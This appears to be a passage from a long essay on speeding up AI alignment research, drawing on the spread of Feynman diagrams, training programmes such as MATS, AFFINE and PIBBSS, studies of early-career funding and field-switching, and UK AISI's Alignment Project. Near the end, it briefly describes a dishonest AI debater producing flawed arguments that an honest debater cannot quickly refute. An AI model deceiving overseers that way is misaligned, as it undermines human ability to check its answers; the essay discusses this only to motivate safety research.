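The postdocs typically stayed for two years and then taught the method to students and colleagues at their next universities. From 1949 to 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Princeton postdocs and the people they trained wrote more than four-fifths of the articles that used them. Written instructions had been available since 1949, but they were rarely enough. One of Dyson's first pupils had to advise a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or leave graduate school, because nobody nearby could teach him. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams at a comparable pace only after they began meeting American colleagues in person in the mid-1950s.

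More than 80% of the 114 authors were still graduate students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams, and most of the others were less than seven years past their doctorates. Older physicists, Kaiser writes, simply did not "re-tool". This is better evidence for the generational argument than the studies of who accepted Darwin or plate tectonics, because it concerns people who could actually use the new method. It does not prove that older physicists could not learn it, since some may have had no need to. But the generation that adopted the diagrams was a group of postdocs who learned the technique in months.

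Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, a paper that Kaiser co-wrote, fitted these data with the equations that epidemiologists use for infections. In one version, *S* is the number of physicists who have not met the idea, *E* the number who are learning it, *I* the number who use it in print, and *N* the total. Then

d*E*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − (ε + μ)*E*

d*I*/d*t* = ε*E* − μ*I*.

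Here β is the rate at which each user passes the idea on, 1/ε is the average learning time and μ is the rate at which people leave the group. The best fit for the United States has a β of about one colleague a year and a learning time of just under four years. At these values, the number of users doubles about every 22 months early on, when almost everyone has yet to learn the idea. Cutting the learning time to one year would reduce the doubling time to about 14 months. Doubling β instead would have almost exactly the same effect.

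The numbers are rough. The same equations give learning times of under eight months for Japan and the Soviet Union. Bettencourt and colleagues find this unexpectedly short, since most of the papers came from graduate students who had trained for years. The comparison is still useful for alignment. A field with few mentors may gain as much by having each of them teach more people as by shortening the course, provided quality does not fall.

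Dyson's pupils had two advantages that alignment fellows lack. They already had a framework, since quantum electrodynamics was about twenty years old and the diagrams were a tool for using it. They could also find out when they were wrong. Two of the postdocs, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated the strength of the electron's magnetism, and their figure agreed very closely with experiment. Eight years later other physicists found algebraic errors in the calculation, but correcting them changed only the fifth decimal place. Princeton in 1948 is a good model for spreading an alignment framework once there is one.

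### Selection for visible results

Without an agreed framework, the obvious way for a short programme to judge its participants is by whether they have produced anything. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who has been a MATS mentor, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this pushes the whole field towards easy problems. He imagines two new graduates who join MATS or a similar programme, or get a short grant.

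Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people use to check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

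The effect builds up quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. In any three months, each person has a 10% chance of a presentable result on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easy one. If funders keep only those with a result after three months, about 5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. After a second round, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 18. If funders instead waited a year, about 17 and 49 would remain, a ratio of less than three to one instead of six to one. But waiting a year would not help much with the kind of problem Soares has in mind, which may produce no presentable result for a decade.

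Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems of their own accord. A newcomer notices the central difficulty, sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns to something more manageable. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful first step. He has tried to train people out of this and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, because people need that background to see where to start. If he is right, a short programme can help only people who already have that background.

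Wentworth's model explains why a field might crowd around easy problems, but it can't show that these are the wrong problems. He acknowledges this and assumes that they are. Some readers questioned that assumption. One argued that Alice may have given up too soon, since the known theoretical objections don't rule out her approach or Bob's. Another compared his criticism to the way many researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching. In reply, Wentworth largely exempted interpretability from his criticism. He thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

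Some first-hand evidence supports his description of short programmes. One MATS mentor who saw a cohort's poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, but granted that deep work is hard to finish in three months. The mentor also noted that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking.

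MATS answers these concerns partly through its extension, which gives most fellows more time with less supervision. To keep fellows from simply adopting their mentors' assumptions, MATS encourages them to "own" their projects and not to defer unnecessarily. Its organisers also think having no mentor is worse, because newcomers without mentors tend to be overconfident and to repeat old mistakes. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar complaint about contrarians who never hear what earlier researchers learned. Individual mentors can also resist the pressure. The mentor who disliked the posters chose the next group of fellows partly for their willingness to spend the whole period thinking and produce nothing.

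The best evidence that MATS can lead to new directions is the work of Timaeus and Simplex, two of the organisations its alumni co-founded. Both study neural networks with mathematics that few machine-learning researchers had used. Timaeus draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and Simplex on computational mechanics, which comes from physics. Neither has given alignment an agreed framework, and both borrowed their mathematics from established subjects. But they do more than run further experiments on someone else's agenda, and a programme that produced only Bobs would not have produced them.

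### AFFINE's month without required results

AFFINE tried to remove the pressure altogether. Thirty people attended its seminar, held in a chateau in the Czech countryside from 28 April to 28 May 2026. The organisers said in their announcement, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, that participants would spend the whole month learning, explaining and debating rather than trying to produce new research. They did not require applicants to know much mathematics or machine learning, and valued honest thinking and quick learning more. Wentworth would presumably disagree with those criteria, although most of the participants had a fair amount of scientific or technical training.

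The seminar dealt with the mentor shortage by having participants teach one another. They picked a topic, read about it, discussed it until they understood it and explained it to someone else. An app let them mark which topics they could teach, so others could book a session. Visiting mentors gave talks and individual advice, but the organisers say participants gained most of their expertise from their peers. In the epidemic equations, peer teaching raises β because people teach while they are still learning. It works for ideas that someone at the seminar already understands, but misunderstandings can spread in the same way.

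The organisers struggled to free participants from the pressure to produce results. Participants did not believe that their output would go unjudged, and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organisers held a compulsory session to tell everyone to stop focusing on visible products. They finally succeeded by telling participants plainly that the goal was ambitious theory, and that they should avoid anything they could make significant progress on in a month.

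A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. These scores show that participants liked the seminar and felt they had learned from it, but not that anyone found part of a framework or came closer to finding one, because a person can feel much less confused after adopting a wrong idea. One month is also too short to judge a long-term effect. MATS fellows gave their own programme 9.4 out of 10, so ratings of this kind barely distinguish a programme built around projects from one that discourages them. AFFINE's organisers admit that they cannot measure whether people thought freely about the whole problem, which was what they most wanted.

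AFFINE's funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), asked for about $180,000 for the seminar and up to $1.6 million to let around ten participants continue for another eleven months. The organisers thought it very likely that, even with the full year, no fellow would produce a clearly promising result. They expected the funding to produce people who understood the problem, could explain it to governments and might later start good organisations.

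Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher who later served as one of the seminar's mentors, criticised the proposal for not explaining how to make someone good at alignment research. In his view, the essential skill is to stay with a confusing problem when there is no obvious next step. When he tried to teach this, his students escaped into easier activities, including studying, where a student knows what to do next even if the subject is difficult, as linear algebra may be.

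Mateusz Bagiński, who led the project, replied that people first need to understand the problem and learn which approaches fail and why. He planned to teach the other skills over the following eleven months, and did not expect most people to acquire them. Mayer's criticism also applies to MATS, since neither programme has shown that it can teach people to find new concepts. A month of study or a summer project may help identify a few people who can do this, but they would need several years of support with no guarantee of a result.

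## Early-career funding

Scientists who spend years on a question that may lead nowhere need an income in the meantime. Young scientists usually earn theirs by working on a senior colleague's grant, which means working on that colleague's questions. A grant of their own lets them choose their questions years sooner. It shortens the wait between training and independent work, but not the training itself, because it doesn't help them learn faster.

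In *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), a survey of space physicists, researchers repeatedly identified their first large grant or fellowship as a turning point in becoming independent, because it let them pursue their own questions and lead other people. But most of those who became established first had several years of steady support while they built their expertise. Early funding can remove the wait for an opportunity, but probably not all of the preparation time.

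### Age at the first major grant

In the United States, biomedical researchers with PhDs who first won a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to lead a project were 34.3 years old on average in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004, according to Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*. Some projections had the age of new grant-holders reaching 48 or 54 by 2016, but the rise levelled off. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives an average of 42.1 for PhDs in the 2025 financial year, and a median of 41. With physicians included, the median was 42.

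The stable average age offers limited reassurance because it includes only scientists who win grants, so those who give up don't raise it. The number of first-time winners fell by 23% in a year, from 2,254 to 1,735, partly because NIH had started paying for more of its grants in full at the outset. The success rate for all applications of this type, from new and established researchers together, fell from 21.6% in 2023 to 13.0% in 2025 (NIH, 2026).

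Waiting for independent funding may use up some of a researcher's good years. Gingras and colleagues studied university professors in Quebec and found that older professors cited more recent work up to age 40, starting from 28, and older work after that. If American biomedical researchers are similar, many of them gain control of their own work at about the age when they start to lose touch with the newest ideas. But the study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't show that individuals change in this way. Among professors who stayed active, the number of highly cited papers they produced each year also rose with age until retirement.

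Alignment research doesn't have this queue. A theorist needs a salary and some time rather than a laboratory, and people in their twenties already get funding to work on alignment. But the funding tends to run out soon. Even a MATS fellow who wins the longest extension has about fifteen months. Evidence from other sciences is therefore more useful to alignment for what it shows about long grants and freedom than for what it shows about age.

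### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding the same kind of research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports people rather than projects. At the time, its appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointments got about two more years of money to wind down. NIH funded defined projects for shorter periods and rarely renewed grants after a failure.

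The economists compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records looked most like the investigators', and then measured how each group's work changed over time.

After their appointments, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. The keywords describing their papers were also newer, which suggests they had moved into less familiar areas.

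The institute may have chosen people who were already about to do great work. Its judges may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show, and no weighting can correct for that. The flops are some evidence against this explanation, since a group of rising stars playing safe should have had fewer of them. But 35% more flops is about what one would expect from people publishing 39% more papers, so it is only modest evidence that they took more risks. The rise in top papers is harder to explain by output alone, but it could reflect the money and prestige of the appointment as much as the freedom.

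These investigators already ran their own laboratories, and the institute gave them freedom because they had done well. The study is good evidence for trusting proven scientists for longer, but it provides little evidence about newcomers.

### Scientists who skipped the postdoc

NIH's Early Independence Award is closer to what alignment would need. Since 2011, it has let a few scientists skip the postdoc, the years of supervised research that usually follow a doctorate. It pays about $250,000 a year for up to five years, not counting the university's overheads.

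*Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared the first 39 winners of the award with 117 researchers who had won a first standard NIH grant of similar size and length. Among those who answered a survey, the early winners had typically done less than a year of research since finishing their training, while the others had done about eight years.

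Skipping those years seems to have done the winners little harm. The papers on which they were first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors, received about two-thirds more citations than the comparison group's. About half of each group went on to win further NIH research grants. The early winners felt less prepared to manage technical staff, but that would be a minor problem for a theorist.

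Selection is an even bigger problem here than in the Howard Hughes study. NIH chose only 10 to 15 people a year, and universities had already decided who could apply. Tinkle and colleagues matched the groups mainly on their grants and fields, which does little to control for how talented people were beforehand. They had also hoped to use winners of similar private awards as a comparison group, but 14 of the 17 they found had won the NIH award as well, so several funders were evidently choosing from the same small group of top researchers.

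The evaluation shows that some exceptional people don't need a long postdoc. Tinkle and colleagues did not determine whether many others could manage without one, or whether early independence makes anyone's thinking more original. NIH cancelled the 2026 round because of administrative delays but expects to offer the award again in 2027.

Europe funds early independence on a much larger scale. In September 2026 the European Research Council (ERC) awarded 421 Starting Grants worth €705 million, or about €1.7 million each (ERC, 2026). Its grants last up to five years, and it was founded to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) tested whether it had done so, using 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013.

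A paper counted as highly novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and if the combination was unusual enough to put the paper in the top 1% of its field that year. The study compared each applicant's papers from the five years before applying with those from the five years after. Early-career scientists who won a grant became more likely to write a highly novel paper than those rejected at the final stage. Winning made no clear difference for established scientists.

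The gap arose mostly because the rejected applicants' chances of producing highly novel work fell steeply, while the winners' chances rose only slightly. Veugelers and colleagues suggest that the rejected applicants may have learned that novelty isn't rewarded. The effect disappeared when they widened the definition of novelty to the top 5% of papers, and they found no sign that the grants led to more highly cited work. The money may protect young scientists from pressure to be conventional without making them much more original.

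### Paying newcomers to start from scratch

Benson-Tilsen's proposal is more radical than any of these programmes. He would pay newcomers to investigate alignment afresh for one to four years, without requiring a project or publication record, because he thinks this is the obvious way to find out whether someone can contribute. He admits that it would be expensive for everyone involved and that most of the newcomers would probably fail.

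It may be a mistake for early-career researchers to abandon their mentors' topics entirely. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) followed more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. The students whose work had the most lasting impact had moved a moderate distance from their mentors' topics, while those who stayed very close or moved furthest away did worse. Many of the most successful began with a subject that was a sideline for their mentor.

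*Don't follow the leader* (2023) found that scientists who wrote at least half their early papers with a superstar did less innovative work of their own than peers who had produced innovative work without such help, though their work was no less cited. Both studies show only correlations, in fields that already had frameworks. Still, they support a version of the proposal in which newcomers learn what earlier researchers tried and then choose their own direction, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's advice about deference.

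AFFINE's planned eleven-month fellowship came closest to putting the idea into practice. Its organisers gave budgets for a cheap version and a full one. The cost per researcher-year is the money needed beyond the seminar, divided by the number of fellows and by 11/12.

| Version | Fellows | Cost beyond the seminar | Cost per researcher-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 3–7 | about $60,000 | about $9,000–22,000 |
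| Full | about 10 | about $1.44 million | about $157,000 |

The minimal fellowship would have paid very small stipends and housed people in Blackpool at a cheap residence for AI safety researchers. The organisers scored the seminar alone at 44 out of 100 for value, the seminar with the minimal fellowship at 70, and the full plan at 100. By these scores, the first $60,000 would add nearly as much value as the next $1.4 million. One organiser later conceded that the scores overrated the minimal version, which would probably miss many of the best applicants.

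Benson-Tilsen recommended paying for at least the minimal fellowship. He thought learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, with little feedback, and that much of what people gained in a month might be wasted without further support. A private donor paid for the seminar, but the longer fellowship had not started when AFFINE next asked for money, about a month after the seminar ended. The organisers were then planning a second seminar for January and wanted two months' minimum-wage pay for themselves.

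### Choosing people without a record

A funder who wants to support unconventional thinkers has to recognise them, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Veugelers and colleagues also found that applicants for the European grants who had published a highly novel paper were less likely to win than others with similar numbers of papers and citations. The coefficients in the working paper imply that if an early-career applicant without such a paper had a 10% chance of winning, a similar applicant with one would have had a chance of just under 7%. For established scientists, the figure would have been just over 7%.

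Science|Business published a reply objecting that the study measures only one kind of novelty, based on unusual combinations of journals, and that the difference in success rates is slight. The first objection is fair. The second understates the difference, because three percentage points is nearly a third of the applicant's chances. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), also reports that the penalty was larger for applicants at less prestigious institutions, where unknown thinkers are more likely to work.

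Other funders also seem reluctant to support novel or risky research. Veugelers and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. They also describe an American programme for risky research that let officials award grants without outside review. Even without that review, the officials were cautious and spent only a small part of the money available, although some of the projects they did fund had transformative results.

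A further difficulty in alignment, one of Benson-Tilsen's readers pointed out, is that the ability to do original work is hard to recognize, perhaps even for the person who has it. Many people wrongly believe they have big ideas. The only way to prove oneself may be years of more conventional technical research, which would put off experienced people from other fields. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and said he didn't know what to do about it.

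AFFINE chose to watch people for a month before selecting fellows, which probably reveals more than an application form. The organisers planned to favour people who helped others learn, and their criteria included being a decent team player. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later mentored at the seminar, thought this was a bad way to select amazing scientists and might rule out some of the most interesting candidates. An organiser replied that they wanted to keep out only people who were recklessly disruptive or too overconfident to be curious, and would welcome awkward geniuses. It may be hard to tell the two groups apart in four weeks.

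### Failure and renewal

If funders can't predict which newcomers will succeed, they can pay for many and accept that most will find nothing. Suppose one newcomer in fifty would make an important conceptual advance within four years. At AFFINE's full rate, paying fifty people for four years would cost about $31 million, less than a twentieth of the European Research Council's September round. There would still be a 36% chance that none of the fifty succeeded. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about 114 people and $71 million.

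The cost could be much lower if people who weren't making progress stopped early. Benson-Tilsen thinks most do, because they can tell it isn't working. If forty of the fifty left after a year, the cost would fall to about $12.5 million. But he also thinks the work takes perseverance, so some of those who left might have succeeded had they stayed.

The one-in-fifty figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it. If the true figure is one in ten thousand, or if the work takes twenty years rather than four, a programme of this kind would probably not help. A large funder could afford the programme, but time is a tighter constraint because a four-year grant uses up most of a five-year timeline.

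Projects that outlast a grant also bring back the pressure for quick results. One of Soares's 25-year projects would need a four-year grant and six renewals. Even if funders renewed the grants of four out of five researchers with nothing to show at each stage, only about a quarter would reach the end. A researcher who understood those odds would start a safer project on the side, much as the rejected European applicants seem to have done.

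Lenient reviews would help, as they may have helped the Howard Hughes investigators. But those investigators had already succeeded at something, and a funder that was equally lenient with unproven newcomers would have to keep paying many who were simply stuck.

In his comments on AFFINE's plan, Benson-Tilsen suggested a way to judge people who have no results. He warned that asking participants to present what they had learned could create pressure to "publish or perish". He wanted them to get full credit for presenting a basic question they still couldn't answer, along with their specific reasons for rejecting the obvious answers. A good reviewer could learn a lot from that, but would have to know the problem well enough to tell a deep difficulty from ordinary confusion, and people who can do that are already in demand as mentors.

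## Moving researchers in from other fields

Alignment could gain some of the experience it lacks by recruiting from other sciences. Mid-career mathematicians and physicists already have research taste, at least in their own subjects, and the years of technical study that Wentworth thinks nothing can replace. Those with permanent posts need no grant to start thinking about alignment, and they can soon supervise students, which would ease the shortage of mentors. Newcomers are also less used to the field's assumptions, which on Kuhn's account makes them more likely to notice where those assumptions fail.

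Replacing five years of training with one year of reading would save four years, as much as a fast course for students would, so any larger gain would have to come from finding the framework sooner. Benson-Tilsen expects insights to come sooner when more people do original research, and hiring people who already do it in other fields is probably the quickest way to raise that number. This works only if their ability carries over to the new field. Several large studies of scientists who change subject have produced conflicting results.

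### The pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides the least encouraging evidence. It finds that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has, a decline it calls the pivot penalty. According to Nature Asia, the 2025 *Nature* version covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents.

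Hill and colleagues measured distance by the journals that researchers cite. Let *A* be a list of how often each journal appears in the references of an author's papers from the past three years, and *B* the same list for one new paper. Treating both lists as vectors, the size of the pivot is

Φ = 1 − (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Φ is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite two journals equally often. If her next paper cites only one of them and a biology journal, in equal proportions, Φ is 0.5. The median Φ among papers published in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19 was 0.60, so moves of this size are ordinary.

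A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Weaker researchers might move more, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. This reduced the gap from about five percentage points to about four, which is still large when the average chance of a hit is 5%. The penalty for larger pivots appeared in 93% of 154 fields and had grown steeper over five decades.

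Papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% by citations. This is evidence against what people who favour outsiders might argue, that outsiders fail often but occasionally succeed spectacularly.

The penalty was only about 28% less steep when the same person published several papers in the same journal, so it isn't mainly caused by readers ignoring unfamiliar authors. Papers from large pivots tended to combine sources in unusual ways, but they lacked the conventional combinations that highly cited papers usually also contain. The people who moved seem to have had enough new ideas but too little knowledge of their new subject.

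To test whether moving causes the fall, Hill and colleagues studied 146,744 researchers who had cited a paper that a journal later retracted. Compared with people who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, these researchers moved further after the retraction, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 percentage points. Those who had repeatedly cited the retracted paper moved even further, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 points. But a retraction can also harm people's work directly, by removing something they had built on.

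### The COVID-19 test

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest match to an urgent new problem that needs researchers from every field at once. Nobody had studied the disease before 2020, but by May of that year 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it. These papers were unusually far from their authors' previous work, with a median pivot of 0.82.

These papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by how often its journal had published hits in the past. COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers that year, presumably because interest in the subject was high. But authors who came from the most distant fields did much worse than those from nearby fields. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared in weaker journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with median or smaller pivots.

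Collaboration did not remove the penalty. COVID papers had about 1.5 more authors than usual for their fields, and more of those authors were working together for the first time. Bigger teams and new co-authors were associated with better results, but the penalty remained within every kind of team, with or without a grant.

A funder hoping to recruit physicists into alignment should take this seriously. But the pandemic differed from alignment in an important way, because virology and epidemiology were mature subjects and some researchers were already close to the problem, with a framework that suited it. If alignment needs a framework that nobody has, nobody is close in that sense. Machine-learning researchers cite the nearest journals, but they may be no closer to the missing concepts than physicists. The COVID papers also show what people could do within a few months of changing fields,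 which is a hard test for anyone.

### Changing discipline before a doctorate

Established scientists who change fields leave behind a reputation and a network of colleagues. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied doctoral applicants, who had little of either to lose. It analysed 171,347 applications to a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 38.5% were for a different subject from that of the applicant's last degree.

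The university admitted 15% of applicants. After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.3% of the overall admission rate. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, would have had the same effect.

Students who changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, the graduation rate for students who had made an average move was 10.7% lower than for those who had stayed in their subject. For a five-year doctorate, that probably means a delay of months rather than years. Students who moved published about as much as their classmates, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most cited.

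Students admitted from other subjects did not outperform their classmates, as they should have if admissions committees had been wrongly rejecting good applicants from those subjects. The committees therefore probably had reasons for caution beyond prejudice.

A recommendation from someone who published in the new subject seemed to help a lot. The penalty for an average move was about 1.1 percentage points without one and about 0.3 with one, a reduction of 74%. This difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternative measures. Such a letter may reassure a committee, or it may show that the applicant has already learned some of the subject. Either way, an outsider to alignment would probably benefit from finding a collaborator in the field before applying.

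These applicants lacked the research skill that makes established scientists worth recruiting, so the study is better evidence of how a field treats newcomers than of what those scientists could contribute.

### Scientists who keep moving

*The Longevity of Innovation* gives the best support for recruiting older outsiders. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, analysed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists from 1900 to 2020, and separated generalists from specialists by how quickly they entered new fields. Counting fields would not do, because anyone who publishes more will tend to touch more of them. Lin and colleagues instead fitted each career to the relation

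*F* ∼ *N*^β,

where *N* is the number of papers a scientist has published so far and *F* is the number of fields those papers cover. The exponent β measures how fast the scientist keeps exploring. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has 0.23. Going from 10 papers to 100 would multiply the number of fields by about five at Simon's rate and by less than two at Abbiendi's.

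Among 87,419 scientists whose careers had lasted at least 40 years, the quarter with the highest β (the generalists) were more likely at every career stage than the quarter with the lowest (the specialists) to write papers in the top 5% on the disruption index. Generalists late in their careers did about as well as specialists at the beginning of theirs. The generalists' scores also fell with age, so they matched the young specialists partly because they had started higher.

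Generalists also relied less on the literature they had learned in training, which fits the idea that each move makes a person a newcomer again. Knowing many subjects can't explain the whole advantage, because papers that cited more fields were less disruptive. Teams of generalists also did better than teams of specialists that cited the same number of fields.

However, the disruption index may be biased in favor of people who change fields. Suppose a physicist writes a biology paper that draws on physics. Biologists may cite her paper without citing the physics behind it, and the index counts this as evidence that her paper has replaced its sources. Generalists also work alone more often, which could explain some of the difference.

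An older study, *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021), also found gains in citations. It compared the topics of the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16. The more a physicist's topics had changed, the more likely the later papers were to be cited more than the earlier ones. This was not because physicists had moved to more fashionable topics, and those who moved published no more slowly than those who stayed.

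Yu and colleagues found high correlations, of about 0.8 to 0.9, but they calculated them from the averages of groups of physicists who had moved similar distances. The correlations are therefore little help in predicting what will happen to any one person. All the moves were also within physics, or at least within what physics journals publish.

### How the conflicting results fit together

| Study | What it compares | Measure of success | Result for people who move |
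| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill and colleagues | Papers near to and far from recent work | Chance of being in the top 5% by citations | Worse |
| Xiang and colleagues | Doctoral applicants from the same and other subjects | Admission, graduation, publications and citations | Worse on the first two, about equal on the others |
| Yu and colleagues | A physicist's early and late papers | Citations within two years | Better |
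| Lin and colleagues | Generalists and specialists over 40 years or more | Chance of being in the top 5% for disruption | Better |

Some of the conflict arises because some studies measure citations and others measure disruption, which is how far a paper displaces its sources. A paper can score high on one and low on the other. But the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the conflict, because Yu and colleagues also counted citations and their physicists gained.

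Time probably explains more. Suppose a physicist has a 5% chance of a hit with each paper in her own subject. After she moves, her first four papers each have a 2% chance and her next twelve each have a 7% chance. A study of single papers would find a penalty just after the move, while a comparison of her work before and after would find that her average had risen to almost 6%. Since Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, her later papers would hardly count as pivots. They got similar results when they used each author's whole earlier record, so time can't be the whole explanation. They leave open whether someone whose first pivot fails should give up or stay and build expertise.

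The favourable studies also leave out many failures. A physicist who moved, published twice and quit would not have the 16 papers that Yu and colleagues required, let alone a 40-year career. They warn about this themselves. If 100 people moved and 30 thrived, a study of only those 30 would make moving look like a good idea, even though the results for all 100 would suggest it was a bad one.

All hundred matter more to someone deciding whether to leave physics, but the best of the thirty might be enough for a field that needs one good framework, provided it can accept the other seventy. Papers that move far from their authors' earlier work are scarce among the most cited, which counts against this possibility but doesn't rule it out, because a new framework might collect few citations at first. Outsiders also produced unusually well-cited work in the biomedical subfields they entered after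 a leading scientist's death, so the penalty for moving depends partly on where people move and when.

The studies suggest recruiting people who have already changed field and done well, and giving them several years before judging the results. A specialist making a first big change of field is a riskier choice. But Lin and colleagues found that generalists had become rarer in all ten disciplines they examined, especially in the natural sciences. Generalists also publish less, so a funder who ranks applicants by number of papers will tend to miss them.

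### Grants for experts outside the field

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to bring in experts from other subjects. Its call, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Total funding was £27 million, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

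Some of the winners are very well established in their fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they are studying what designers can achieve by controlling what a system remembers and forgets, which isn't possible with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who both come from physics, are working on a way to train neural networks that should make the results easier to predict. Both projects bring in concepts from other fields instead of adding to an existing alignment programme. The grants are too recent for anyone to know whether those concepts help.

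UK AISI tries to let experts from other fields work on alignment without first mastering it. Its researchers take a proposal for aligning AI, sketch the full argument that a developer would need to show that it was safe, and look for gaps. They then try to state each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing subject. For example, in a debate between AI systems, a dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest debater would take impractically long to find. A complexity theorist, who studies how much computation problems require, can look for debate rules that prevent this.

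UK AISI thinks existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there are now, and that most of these problems don't depend on one another. Recruiting theorists to work on them should reduce the pivot penalty, because the theorists stay close to their own field. But in Soares's terms, this adds people to the work that divides easily and doesn't speed up the serial work of finding new concepts. Some of the divisible work may still produce new concepts. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI compares the results it hopes for to entropy, a concept that made information theory far more tractable, and suspects that formalising some intuitive ideas in AI security would have the same effect.

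UK AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, it was no longer taking applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who heard about the project too late would have had to wait, which matters when timelines are short.

### Fellowships and conferences

The PIBBSS Fellowship has recruited researchers from other fields since 2022. They usually have a doctorate or are close to one, and the fellowship pairs them with alignment mentors for about three months. The organisation that runs it was also called PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) but is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

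The first cohort had 20 fellows, including about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, and four people from physics and complex systems. The organisers' own impression was that six to ten fellows made interesting progress, and that the programme changed what about 12 went on to do or think. They also acknowledged problems. Fellows wrote up too little of their work, and academic careers pushed some of them towards formal papers, which are slow to produce. Those who tried to apply ideas from subjects such as evolutionary biology to current AI often lacked the necessary machine-learning vocabulary, much as the pivot studies would predict.

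By 2024 the fellows were more senior, and PIBBSS reported that their work was more sophisticated and complete. Six of eight mentors rated the results 7 out of 10 or higher. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended parts of singular learning theory, which Timaeus also uses. He also considered supervising doctoral students in AI safety, which could let one recruit train several others.

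Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a neural network's activity into separate features. He found that the features tend to occur together in ways that a common simplifying assumption rules out. This work was useful and took him a summer, but it improves an existing method. Another fellow, Mateusz Bagiński, investigated the basic concepts of mind and agency and later led AFFINE's seminar. The cohort worked more on existing AI systems than earlier cohorts had, and the organisers wanted a better balance of research directions the following year.

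The PIBBSS fellowship now has over 73 alumni, and its first winter cohort of about 20 began in Cape Town in November 2026. It pays fellows $3,000 a month and provides housing, which is probably enough for a postdoc, but a professor with a family would have to give up a lot to join.

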